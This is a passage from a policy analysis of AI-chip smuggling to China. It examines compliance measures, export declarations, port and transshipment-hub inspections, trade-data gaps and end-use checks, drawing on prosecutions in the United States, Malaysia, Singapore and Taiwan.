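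Some chip companies already do more than the law requires. Grunewald and Fist list "compliance-plus" measures that some companies had taken against smuggling to Russia, as described by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. The companies use software to look for signs of smuggling, verify customers' addresses and ask how and where customers will use the chips. They forbid resale in their contracts, audit their distributors' sales and practices, and give employees a way to report smuggling anonymously.

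Grunewald and Fist think these measures would help, but are unlikely to reduce smuggling dramatically if companies apply them only to their own customers. They want Nvidia to require similar checks from the firms that distribute its chips, and to stop supplying those that refuse. Sellers would also give BIS detailed plans in confidence, and BIS would periodically verify that the sellers were following them.

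Audits of distributors are probably the most valuable item on the list, because they cover the distributor's own customers. In the Tampa case, an auditor reviewing Raymond's sales might have asked why a property company needed AI chips, unless Raymond had falsified his books. A contract that forbids resale is less useful, since a short-lived front company has no reason to respect it.

Huang told the Senate that no company could stop smuggling alone. He promised to share information with the government and pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's new software for detecting smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist had already proposed a way for BIS to collect some of that information from every seller. Their sale-notification rule would require companies to report transfers of more than 100 controlled servers on a standard form, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. They believe BIS could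 do this with its existing powers and budget, and that the burden on sellers would be small because large firms already track such sales and small ones make few of them.

The database would let BIS add up orders that a buyer spread across several sellers. If a new cloud company bought 150 servers from each of four resellers, BIS would see 600 servers going to a company that might have room for 150. The rule would also make some cases easier to prove, because officials would mainly need evidence that an unreported sale took place, rather than evidence of what the reseller knew about the buyer.

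A buyer could avoid the rule by placing five orders for 100 servers each, unless BIS counted related orders together. The Tampa exports might also have escaped it, since 400 A100s would fill only 50 eight-chip servers. With a month allowed for reporting, the forms, like the monthly carrier reports that Harithas proposed, might arrive too late to stop a first shipment. Officials would still have to find out who was behind each buyer, and BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on its staff in May 2024.

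These measures do little about dishonest employees. One smuggler told The Information, a technology news site, that he had obtained thousands of chips through "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives. Prosecutors allege that insiders at Supermicro arranged false sales themselves. Colleagues are the most likely to notice, and Grunewald and Fist want Congress to reward them for reporting it. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, or about $5 million each on average. A Senate bill from April 2025 would create a similar programme for export controls and fund it from penalties. An employee would usually have to wait for the case to end before receiving any money, and might lose their job long before then.

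## Whether diversion can be seen at the port of departure

A false buyer who deceives the seller, or has help inside the company, still has to get the hardware out of the country. If it leaves from the United States, American officers can stop it at the port without asking another government. For most shipments, though, they see only the declaration that the exporter or its freight forwarder files.

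### What the exporter declares

Exporters must file Electronic Export Information for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for cheaper goods that need a licence. Christopher O'Neill, a BIS special agent, sets out this duty in *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement against Fanyue Gong, one of the men charged in the Gatekeeper case.

The exporter describes the goods and gives a tariff code, a quantity and a value. It names itself, the forwarder, any intermediate consignee, the final consignee and the country of destination, and states whether the goods need a licence. For goods on the US control list, it normally adds the classification number, such as 4A090 for a computer with controlled chips.

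The classification number would help officers most, but the exporter chooses it. Tariff codes are too broad to replace it, because a server with eight H100s generally shares a code with ordinary servers. The declared value can be more revealing. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who bought hardware for the Gatekeeper ring, paid $180,000 for each of his first baseboards, so a pallet of ten would be worth $1.8 million. Few pallets of ordinary computer parts are worth that much, so a smuggler who lies about what the goods are also has a reason to understate their value.

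Customs services have historically put most of their effort into imports, which bring in duties and can include goods that harm the country's own people, such as drugs and unsafe food. Exports bring in little revenue, and the US Constitution forbids taxing them at all. Export filings are also used to compile trade statistics, and the law against false filings that O'Neill cites is in the part of the US Code that governs the census. American officers can stop an outbound shipment, but they largely rely on the exporter's declaration unless someone has a reason to doubt it.

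### Choosing what to open

US Customs and Border Protection, which runs the filing system, cannot open every outbound crate, so its officers have to pick out suspicious shipments, such as those that combine a new exporter, a high value and a consignee that only forwards goods. They can hold a shipment, compare the invoice and air waybill with the declaration, X-ray or open the boxes, and ask BIS whether the goods need a licence. Then they either release the goods or detain them while the exporter answers questions. They can go further and seize the goods, which the government may end up keeping. Officers have little time to choose which air shipments to inspect, because exporters may file as late as two hours before departure.

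Which consignments officers open matters far more than how many they open. Suppose 10,000 consignments leave an airport in a week and five contain diverted servers. Officers who open 100 at random will find a diverted consignment about once every 20 weeks. If warning signs flag 200 consignments, including three of the five, officers who open half of those at random will find an average of three every two weeks. These numbers are invented. There appears to be no public count of how many outbound shipments American officers open or how many AI servers they detain.

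The Gatekeeper case gives a little evidence, because the ring used several ways out of the country. In November 2024 a courier collected Hsu's first 60 baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong, with little difficulty according to The Wire China. Three months later, BIS agents stopped his next load in Atlanta. The magazine gives no reason, so the detention may have resulted from routine screening or from an existing investigation. Another method, disguising the goods, allegedly worked until somebody tipped off the agents.

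Detention can produce evidence even when officers are unsure what they have found, because the owner has to explain the goods to get them back. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), another BIS agent's sworn statement, agents removed hardware from the ring's New Jersey warehouse, and BIS then sent a detention notice to a man who presented himself as the owner's lawyer. Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company, and others then allegedly planned a false account of the customer to get the goods released. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty.

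### "Adapters" for Toronto

According to O'Neill, Gong hired workers, whom the ring called engineers, to visit warehouses around New York and cover Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels that read "SANDKYAN". No company of that name seems to exist. One worker told agents he had relabeled products four or five times. The outer boxes also got new labels, with false product numbers and the description "Adapter Group".

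From 12 March 2025 until at least 13 May, a New York shipping company filed export declarations for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". It marked them "no license required", left the classification number blank, and gave the destination as an air freight facility near Toronto's international airport. Agents believe that at least one load of "adapters" from this period went to Hong Kong.

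A blank classification number is a weak warning sign by itself, because many ordinary goods are not on the control list and real adapters might not need a number. O'Neill regards leaving the number blank as a known way to hide what a shipment contains. The blank would be more suspicious alongside the other facts that agents found. The declared exporter's Colorado address was a shared office where nobody had heard of the company. Agents could find no valid bank account or business activity for it, and its contact person worked for a technology firm in Shenzhen.

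Most of these facts were not in the declaration. An officer would have needed to visit the address or recognise the contact's name, and neither was likely for one consignment of adapters among thousands. Comparing documents might have been quicker. A bill of lading from mid-March named a Hong Kong logistics company as both the intermediate and final consignee of three pallets of "adapter groups". If the matching declaration gave Toronto as the destination, as the others did, it contradicted the bill of lading.

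Officers who opened the boxes would have had a better chance of detecting the diversion, but they could still have missed it. The boards under the stickers had eight large processors and came in packaging that looked the same as Nvidia's. An officer who had seen a photograph of an Nvidia baseboard could have recognised one, but officers trained to look for cash and guns might have accepted the label. Running the board in a server would allow software to show the true model, but that is hardly practical at an airport.

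The relabelling also created new evidence. A label the group discussed on 8 May gave the country of origin as China, but boxes agents saw five days later were marked "Made in Taiwan". Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering seals. When another conspirator told an employee of his company to put false labels on a separate batch of chips, Yuan allegedly told the employee not to because they would look suspicious. The employee removed Nvidia's labels without replacing them.

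Investigators discovered the scheme through a tip, not a port inspection. Two days after the tip about the New Jersey warehouse, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent went there and asked a worker why he was changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes". BIS detained the equipment on 13 May, and the agents recovered more than $30 million worth of goods. Inspection might have exposed the scheme during the previous two months, but there is no sign that officers opened any of the loads that left for Canada.

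### Servers for Kuala Lumpur

A smuggler does not have to disguise the hardware if he can truthfully declare it for a country that requires no licence. Until November 2026, an exporter could send H100 servers to an independent Malaysian company and mark the declaration "no license required". An officer who opened the crate would find the declared servers, and the exporter might have lied only about what would happen to them after they arrived.

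EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles prosecution of this kind. The shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and their papers looked valid when they left because, prosecutors said, exports to those countries did not then need licences. EconoTimes does not name the defendants, so the prosecution could be either of two cases. In one, prosecutors charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* values the chips they allegedly exported to China at tens of millions of dollars.

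The other is the $300 million case against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, whom federal officers arrested on 1 October 2026. Bill Essayli, a senior federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said that Lui allegedly used "false paperwork and shipments through third countries", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). The three counts are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling goods out of the country and conspiracy to launder money.

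Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that Lui and others allegedly sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore during 2023 and 2024, with documents that named permissible end users and destinations. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator is said to have later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

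If the description of those 27 servers was accurate, no inspection in Los Angeles could have shown that they were going to China. An officer could have asked who the Malaysian end user was and whether it had a data centre, but the seller would normally ask those questions and has far more time to do so. The best clue was who paid, which appears in bank records but not on the export declaration. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies have little use for that many AI servers, so the payments suggested that somebody else was the buyer.

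The goods in the alleged Supermicro scheme also left the United States undisguised. Kovar describes servers that went from the United States to Taiwan and then to another company, where people repackaged them before sending them to China. EconoTimes reports that some of the equipment went on to China in unmarked boxes. On these accounts, an inspection at the American port would have found genuine servers in ordinary boxes.

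By value, mislabelling at American ports seems to be the smaller problem. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the Gatekeeper ring's exports and attempted exports at $160 million or more. Prosecutors put Lui's at over $300 million and the Supermicro scheme at $2.5 billion. The ring apparently did not mislabel everything it handled, but even if it had, mislabelled goods would make up about 5% of the combined total. Three prosecutions are a poor sample, however, and well-disguised shipments may be the least likely to be prosecuted.

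### What the November 2026 rule changes

Truthful declarations became less useful to smugglers on 19 November 2026, when BIS's licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect. BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from other countries and transfers within the five. Goods for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

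An officer who opens a crate of H100 servers bound for Kuala Lumpur can now ask for a licence or for proof that the exclusion applies. The table compares what officers would find before and after the rule, assuming that the goods are really going to China and that no Chinese parent company appears in the papers.

| What the exporter declares | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for a Malaysian user, without a licence | Looks lawful even when opened | Violation visible from the papers |
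| Servers for a Malaysian front company that has obtained a licence | No licence needed | Looks lawful even when opened |
| Servers in Malaysia for a user falsely described as American | Looks lawful even when opened | Looks lawful unless someone checks the user |
| "Adapters" for Malaysia | Inspection can expose the lie | Inspection can expose the lie |
| Servers for a front company in Canada or Australia | Looks lawful even when opened | Looks lawful even when opened |

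Port checks help most with the cases in the first row. Officers can hold a shipment that lacks a required licence without having to guess the exporter's intentions, and a computer can flag many such declarations before anyone goes to the warehouse. Where there is a licence, officers can compare its item, quantity and consignee with the shipment. If BIS has approved 100 servers for a data centre in Johor and 150 are on the pallets, officers can ask about the extra 50.

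False paperwork can still hide the end user. Officers at the port can confirm that a licence is genuine and matches the goods, but they cannot tell whether the company that obtained it will keep the servers. On one pallet in New Jersey, agents found an invoice for the sale of 100 H200s to an Australian company, with delivery to Australia, which is not among the five countries. O'Neill does not say whether the sale was real. Servers bound for China could ship with a similar invoice, and the rule would not require a licence for them.

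The exclusion for American companies is another weak point. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers only "qualifying" end users and recipients, and that the party sending the goods must report to BIS. But two of the alleged or admitted front companies in recent cases, Hao Global in Houston and Janford Realtor in Tampa, were American. A similar company could claim to be placing its own servers in a Malaysian data centre. The report would give BIS a company and a location to check, which it did not have before, but someone would need to check them before the servers moved on. For a short time, officers must also account for a conditional 30-day clause that exempts some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect.

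The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down, after reports that it had ignored smuggling. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and further licence requirements, but it has not promised more inspectors at ports. These measures could change behaviour abroad more than at American airports.

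### Whether the hardware is too big to hide

In 2025, according to Quartz, Huang said there was no evidence that AI hardware was being diverted and that servers weighing "nearly two tons" were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, contradicted him before Congress: "It's happening," he said. "It's a fact." Huang has since conceded that smuggling takes place, but his point about weight is partly right.

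How easy the hardware is to hide depends on how the smuggler ships it. By Harithas's figure, 609 loose H100s fit in one small freight box. Mounted eight to a baseboard, the same chips would make up about 76 baseboards and fill about eight pallets, based on a message from Gong's labelling group that lists 30 units, apparently baseboards, on three pallets. The same number of complete servers, at roughly 130 kilograms each, would weigh about ten tonnes. Huang's figure of two tons is closer to the weight of a full rack of Nvidia's newer chips than to that of a single H100 server.

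Smugglers can hide loose chips in almost any cargo. Quartz reports that they have put them in shipments labelled as tea or toys, and packed them with live lobsters. They could not hide a rack this way, but ten tonnes is an ordinary load for a truck, and airports handle heavier consignments every day. The Gatekeeper ring brought three semi-trailer trucks to collect its hardware from a warehouse, not knowing that the warehouse was the government's.

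A large shipment is easy to see, but an officer needs a reason to suspect it is unlawful. The orders that reached the New Jersey logistics company usually gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but didn't describe their contents. A smuggler also has no need to hide two tonnes of servers if they are truthfully declared as servers bound for Malaysia.

A shipment's weight limits how a smuggler can mislabel it. Carriers weigh cargo to price it and load it safely, so the declared weight has to be roughly right and the false description has to fit it. Several hundred kilograms of adapters is believable, but a two-tonne liquid-cooled cabinet would be much harder to pass off as something else. Smugglers can take a rack apart, but they then have to rebuild it at the destination. The move from H100 servers to complete racks may therefore make mislabelling harder, without affecting diversion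 that depends on a false end user.

### Servers that never pass an American port

Inspection at American ports cannot stop a server that goes from an Asian factory to an Asian buyer. BIS can refuse a licence where the sale needs one, but only the exporting country's customs service can check whether the goods being shipped match the licence.

The share of AI servers that bypass the United States in this way does not seem to be public, and the known diversion cases are only a rough guide. The U.S. Department of Justice says the Supermicro defendants conspired to divert servers assembled in the United States. That scheme accounts for nearly half of the diverted or missing hardware that Epoch AI found evidence of. If all of those servers left from American ports, American officials had export records for nearly half of that hardware. That is an upper limit for the scheme, since some of the servers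 may have come from factories elsewhere.

Much of the rest may never have passed through an American port. Most of it is the missing processors of Megaspeed, which imported its hardware into Southeast Asia, where Asian factories could supply it directly. In August 2026, according to EconoTimes, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China. Two months later, Malaysia announced that it had stopped servers worth $12.2 million in transit between two other Asian countries. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers were falsely declared as electric components. The alleged false declaration resembles the one in New Jersey, but a foreign customs service had to detect it.

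American officials could learn more about these goods without opening the crates. Server makers know the serial number and first destination of every machine they ship from Taiwan or Malaysia, and BIS could require those records as a condition of a licence. Harithas's digital waybills would serve a similar purpose. Such records would show where a server was supposed to go, but a customs officer would still have to check that it was on the right aircraft.

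Some invented figures illustrate how much port inspection might achieve. Suppose 60% of diverted hardware leaves from an American port, smugglers mislabel a tenth of that, and officers catch a fifth of the mislabelled goods. Inspection would then stop about 1% of all diversion (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2). If the licence rule pushed smugglers into mislabelling half of what they sent through American ports, and officers still caught a fifth, inspection would stop 6%. In both cases, American port officers could not reach the other 40% of diverted hardware. The calculation leaves out shipments that officers stop because a licence is missing. It also assumes that smugglers neither obtain licences through front companies nor switch to other countries.

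## Whether diverted goods can be caught at transshipment hubs

A server that leaves Los Angeles or Taipei truthfully declared as bound for Malaysia must leave Malaysia before it can reach China. Malaysian customs officers can stop it then if they can identify the right crate and have the legal authority to hold it. In 2024, Harithas expected officers at transit hubs to do badly because smugglers could exploit gaps between national customs services. Since then, Malaysia and Taiwan have stopped some large shipments, and Singapore has charged local companies and executives.

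### What an officer at a hub sees

Diverted servers are a small part of a very large trade. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Taiwanese trade figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Computer systems include laptops as well as AI servers, and much of the growth probably went into Malaysia's new data centres. The 30 AI servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, about 0.7% of the value of Taiwan's March 2025 exports.

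Many goods at a hub never formally enter the country. They stay in a free-trade zone, an area beside a port or airport where firms can store, repack and send on foreign goods without paying import duty. Customs services generally ask for less paperwork there, since they have no duty to collect.

Each leg of the journey also starts with new paperwork. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends 30 servers to a trading company in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Taiwanese customs records an export of servers to Malaysia. While the servers are in a warehouse, the trading company sells them to a second company, which hires a different forwarder and books them to Hong Kong as computer parts. The forwarder combines them with other customers' cargo under a master air waybill, which describes the load as general cargo and names only the forwarders at each end. The forwarder's own paperwork lists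 the parts and names the second company, but probably not the Taiwanese factory or the first buyer. To connect the two legs, a customs officer would need the Taiwanese export declaration or the servers' serial numbers.

An officer who finds the servers may have no power to seize them. American reexport rules bind the smuggler, but a Malaysian or Singaporean officer enforces local law, which may not forbid the onward shipment. Hong Kong's government has long said that it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong, and at least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Some of these sales claims may be false, but the companies evidently don't expect to get in trouble for making them.

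In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). No customs service could track every crate in a trade that large. In July, Malaysia adopted a more practical rule that required shippers to ask for permission.

### Comparing both ends of the trade

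An international shipment should leave two official records, one in the country it departs from and one in the country where it arrives. For a product with a given tariff code, analysts can compare the total value one country recorded sending to another with the total the second country recorded receiving. The importer's figure is normally a little higher because import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values do not. A much larger difference suggests that somebody described the goods differently in the two records or left them out of one.

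Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' records of server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Freight cannot explain much of the $3.2 billion gap, since adding 10% for freight would raise Malaysia's figure only to $0.66 billion.

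Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler who sends servers from Malaysia has a reason to declare them as something else, such as computer parts, because a truthful export declaration could attract American attention and, since July 2025, has required a Malaysian permit. He has less reason to lie when the servers arrive in China, because China does not enforce American controls and a false import declaration could get him into trouble there. The servers would then appear as servers in China's import figures and as computer parts in Malaysia's export figures. In both of the Malaysian seizures described below, officers found AI servers declared as components.

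The gap could also have innocent causes. Import statistics usually list the country where goods were made, while export statistics list the destination the exporter knows about. If a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who sells them on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make many servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023, and that Supermicro's new capacity there, which began shipping at the end of 2024, could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If we assume, purely for illustration, a price of $100,000 a rack, Supermicro's maximum output would be worth $6 billion a year. Slightly more than half of that would have to reach China through third countries to explain the whole gap. That seems like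 a lot, but a smaller amount could explain part of it.

Honest exporters and importers also disagree about whether a half-assembled machine is a server or a part. Malaysia may leave some goods that only pass through a free-trade zone out of its export statistics. Declared values can also differ if a trader reports a low value on export and a high one on import. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January make little difference over a two-year period.

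Further comparisons could help explain the gap. If Malaysia's records of servers sent to Japan matched Japan's records of servers from Malaysia, general differences in bookkeeping would be a poor explanation for the gap with China. A gap that widened each time Nvidia released a new chip, and did not appear for printers or laptops, would be stronger evidence of smuggling. The two totals alone support little more than Juniewicz's statement that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

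If the whole gap were smuggled hardware at $50,000 a chip, the price in the order CNAS described, it would amount to about 64,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate therefore doesn't depend on the Malaysian figures. If that estimate is right, most smuggled hardware either took other routes or doesn't show up in this comparison.

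Comparing trade totals could not have stopped a shipment, because governments publish them weeks or months after the goods have moved. The totals also do not include the exporter, flight or chip model. By the time an analyst sees that China recorded unusually many servers from Malaysia in March, those servers are running. The comparison is more useful for deciding where to look next. For example, Malaysian customs could respond to the gap by opening more consignments of "computer components" bound for China or Hong Kong.

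Two cooperative governments could go further and match individual customs declarations before the goods moved on. If Taiwan's customs service told Malaysia's about every shipment of AI servers bound for Malaysia, Malaysian officers could ask any importer who tried to send similar-looking crates abroad where the servers were. China is unlikely to provide such records, but most earlier legs of the journey are between countries that work with the United States.

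### Shipments that name the chip

Commercial trade databases sometimes include descriptions of individual shipments, and a few exporters name the chip in them. C4ADS used such data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. An eight-chip H100 server would cost more than that, at $320,000, if each chip were priced at $40,000.

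An earlier study by the open-source research group AEOW/INPACT (2025) used the same approach and found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, that went through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. One route ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam to a company in Suzhou.

These shipments are far too small to explain the Malaysian trade gap. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents and would have missed a shipment labelled "electric components". Comparing national totals can pick up mislabelled servers but cannot identify them. The people behind the 50 shipments may have described their goods truthfully because they had no reason to lie at the hub. If so, a local permit rule would either stop them or lead them to lie to customs, which would at least give officers grounds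 to seize the goods.

The routes are informative even though the amounts are small. Vietnam and India are not among the five countries that BIS singled out in its November 2026 licence rule, although sales to Vietnam already needed a licence. A smuggler blocked in Malaysia could try India, where some restricted chips had already been transferred between flights.

### What the hubs have stopped

Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan have each acted under their own laws, and with very different results.

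| Case | What led to detection | What authorities recovered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, charges from February 2025 | Anonymous tip | A house and bank funds | Five people and six companies charged |
| Malaysia, June 2026 | Customs action in an airport free-trade zone | 72 servers | Linked to the October investigation |
| Malaysia, October 2026 | Inspection in the same zone | 30 servers | Under investigation |
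| Taiwan, indictment of August 2026 | Unclear | 56 of 130 servers | Eight or nine people charged |

Malaysia's permit rule took effect on 14 July 2025. Anyone who wants to export or ship high-performance American AI chips must notify the government at least 30 days beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). They must also tell the government if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the chips. The rule also covers goods in transit through Malaysia.

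The rule gives Malaysian officers two advantages that hubs usually lack. They get a month's notice, which gives them time to ask about the buyer, whereas an American officer may get two hours' warning of an air shipment. They also no longer have to prove that servers are going to China, because a missing permit is enough. But the notice comes from the shipper, so officers get advance warning only of shipments whose owners are willing to declare them.

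Officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport made both known seizures. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" and worth 52.9 million ringgit, about US$13 million, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. On 15 October they seized 30 servers that were declared as electric components and had no permit.

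Fortune reports that Malaysian customs believes a single syndicate was behind the October shipment and four other smuggling attempts, including the one in June. If so, the syndicate lost $13 million of hardware and then used the same airport, with nearly the same false description, four months later. Either it expected most of its shipments to get through or it had no better route. Officers may also have learned from the June seizure what to look for, although customs has not explained why they inspected the October shipment. A Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment has been called in to help, and officials have declined to name the shipment's origin or destination.

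Scanners expose some false descriptions more easily than others. In 2023, Hong Kong customs seized integrated circuits declared as wood pulp. Pulp is a uniform organic material and circuits are full of metal, so an X-ray image would look wrong even to an officer who knew nothing about chips. A server declared as "computer components" is much harder to catch by X-ray because the image would match the description. An officer would have to open the box or question its declared value.

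Scanners therefore help mainly by forcing smugglers to declare their cargo as something that looks similar on a scan. A customs service looking for AI servers can then routinely scan shipments declared as pulp, furniture or frozen fish, leave most of them unopened, and spend its time opening crates declared as electronics.

Singapore's case is larger, involving servers reportedly worth $390 million, and shows that a hub may recover little when it learns of diversion late. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia Group, a set of related technology companies, told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers they were buying. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Supermicro went to companies in Singapore and were then exported to Malaysia. A man linked to another company, Luxuriate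 Your Life, allegedly told Supermicro that his firm would keep the servers and lease them out.

The main charges concern these alleged lies to the suppliers, with further counts of money laundering and, for one defendant, fraudulent trading. Nobody is charged with unlawfully exporting AI chips. Prosecutors can therefore win without showing where the servers ended up, which helps if the servers can't be traced beyond Malaysia. But fraud law would not reach a buyer who told his supplier the truth about his plans and later changed them. Nor does it give customs officers at Singapore's airport anything to check, because the alleged offence took place in an email to Dell.

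In November 2026 police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies he helped to run had purportedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police allege that he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were proceeds of Aperia's fraud. If the purchases were real, hundreds of servers changed owner inside Singapore, and an investigator who knew only about the original sale would not have known which company to ask about them.

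Reports disagree about how the case began. Chua and AsiaOne describe an anonymous tip, and AsiaOne adds that, according to Singapore's home affairs minister, the tip did not come from any country. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that the case came to light after an American investigation into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. The minister's account is more specific, and the American investigation may explain why the case attracted so much attention. Neither account describes customs officers finding the servers by inspecting cargo.

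The police have secured a house valued at S$55 million, which its owner may not sell, and about S$1 million in bank accounts. Together these are worth about US$43 million, or 11% of the reported value of the servers. Losing them would hurt the defendants if they are convicted, but it would not take any computing power away from whoever has the servers now.

Singapore's trade figures would not have revealed the alleged scheme. In February 2025 a minister told Parliament that less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from products sold to Singapore and physically delivered there. But 1% of Nvidia's revenue was then more than $1 billion a year, and the servers in this case came from other manufacturers, so Nvidia's sales figures may not have included them.

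Taiwanese authorities intercepted 56 of the 130 B300 servers in the Keelung case. Prosecutors put the profit on the 74 that allegedly reached China at more than $21.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers*. That is about $286,000 a server. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the defendants include one person from Nvidia and two from Supermicro. Its headline gives nine people charged, while EconoTimes and Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) give eight.

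Stopping 43% of the servers in a scheme is a good result by the standards of this trade. It is stronger evidence for customs checks if officers found the 56 servers during an inspection. If they were already following the suspects, the success belongs more to investigators than to the port. Taiwan is also an imperfect example of a transit hub, because it makes most of the world's AI servers. If these servers were first shipped from Taiwan, the authorities stopped them at the departure stage, and the case supports upstream enforcement by a government other than the United States.

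### How far the trail can be followed

How practical it is to trace goods after departure depends partly on where the investigator starts. An investigator who starts with a server in China can often find the first buyer quickly. In November 2026, after servers with banned Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the equipment to a customer in Malaysia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. The company said it did not know how the equipment had got from there to Shanghai.

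Gigabyte knew about its own sale but nothing about what happened afterward. Harithas argued that tracing goods forward from the sale is harder, and the Singapore case supports him. The servers are known to have gone to Malaysia, but the alert that started the investigation listed their final destination as unknown.

Officers can, however, stop goods at a hub without tracing them. The Malaysian officers who opened the October shipment needed only a false declaration or a missing permit, and they found both. They did not need to know who had made the servers or who would use them. Harithas's argument is weaker against this kind of enforcement, provided the hub has its own law against the shipment and its officers can recognise an AI server.

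He also wrote before officials at the hubs had tried very hard to catch diverted goods. Malaysia had no permit rule for these chips until July 2025, so its officers had little reason to look for them, and a low number of seizures in 2023 or 2024 is poor evidence of what they could have found. The two seizures reported here, both within 15 months of the new rule, show that determined officers at a hub can catch large loads, at least while smugglers are still adjusting.

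The known seizures do not show how many shipments get through. The Malaysian and Taiwanese seizures total 158 servers. If each server held eight chips, each as powerful as 2.5 H100s (a generous assumption for the Malaysian servers), that would be about 3,200 H100-equivalents, or 0.5% of Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling to the end of 2025. Some seizures probably go unreported, and the permit rule may have deterred other shipments. Still, the hubs would have to be stopping many times more than is publicly known to make a large difference to China's supply.

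Public cases cannot settle whether hubs can catch diverted goods, because a shipment that passes through Kuala Lumpur unnoticed produces no case. A hub could get a better answer cheaply by opening some consignments at random, as well as those it finds suspicious. If Malaysian officers opened 300 randomly chosen consignments of "computer components" leaving the airport zone and found no AI servers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such consignments contained any. If they found servers in six, or 2% of the sample, they would have good reason to think that most diverted servers were getting past them.

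## Whether missing hardware can be found after delivery

A diverted server that gets past every port will be missing from the data centre where its buyer said it would be. Officials can discover this by visiting the site, and the chip's designer may discover it remotely if the server can report its location. By then the server is probably in China and beyond recovery, but its serial number identifies a buyer who may be waiting for another delivery.

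### How an end-use check works

Officials use end-use checks to confirm who holds exported goods and how they are being used. BIS conducts pre-licence checks before it approves a sale and post-shipment verifications after the goods arrive, according to an audit of the controls on Russia and Belarus by the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG, 2026).

Officers first have to choose whom to visit, using licence applications, American export filings and tips. Before November 2026, sales from Taiwanese factories to Malaysia generally left no American paperwork, so officers needed the server maker's records or a tip to learn of most of them.

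An officer checking on delivered hardware needs the consent of the host government and the company, and normally arranges the visit in advance. Under a 2022 BIS policy, a company can go onto the Unverified List if its government delays a check for 60 days, and onto the Entity List after another 60. This gives governments a reason to cooperate, but a buyer with something to hide could still have four months to prepare.

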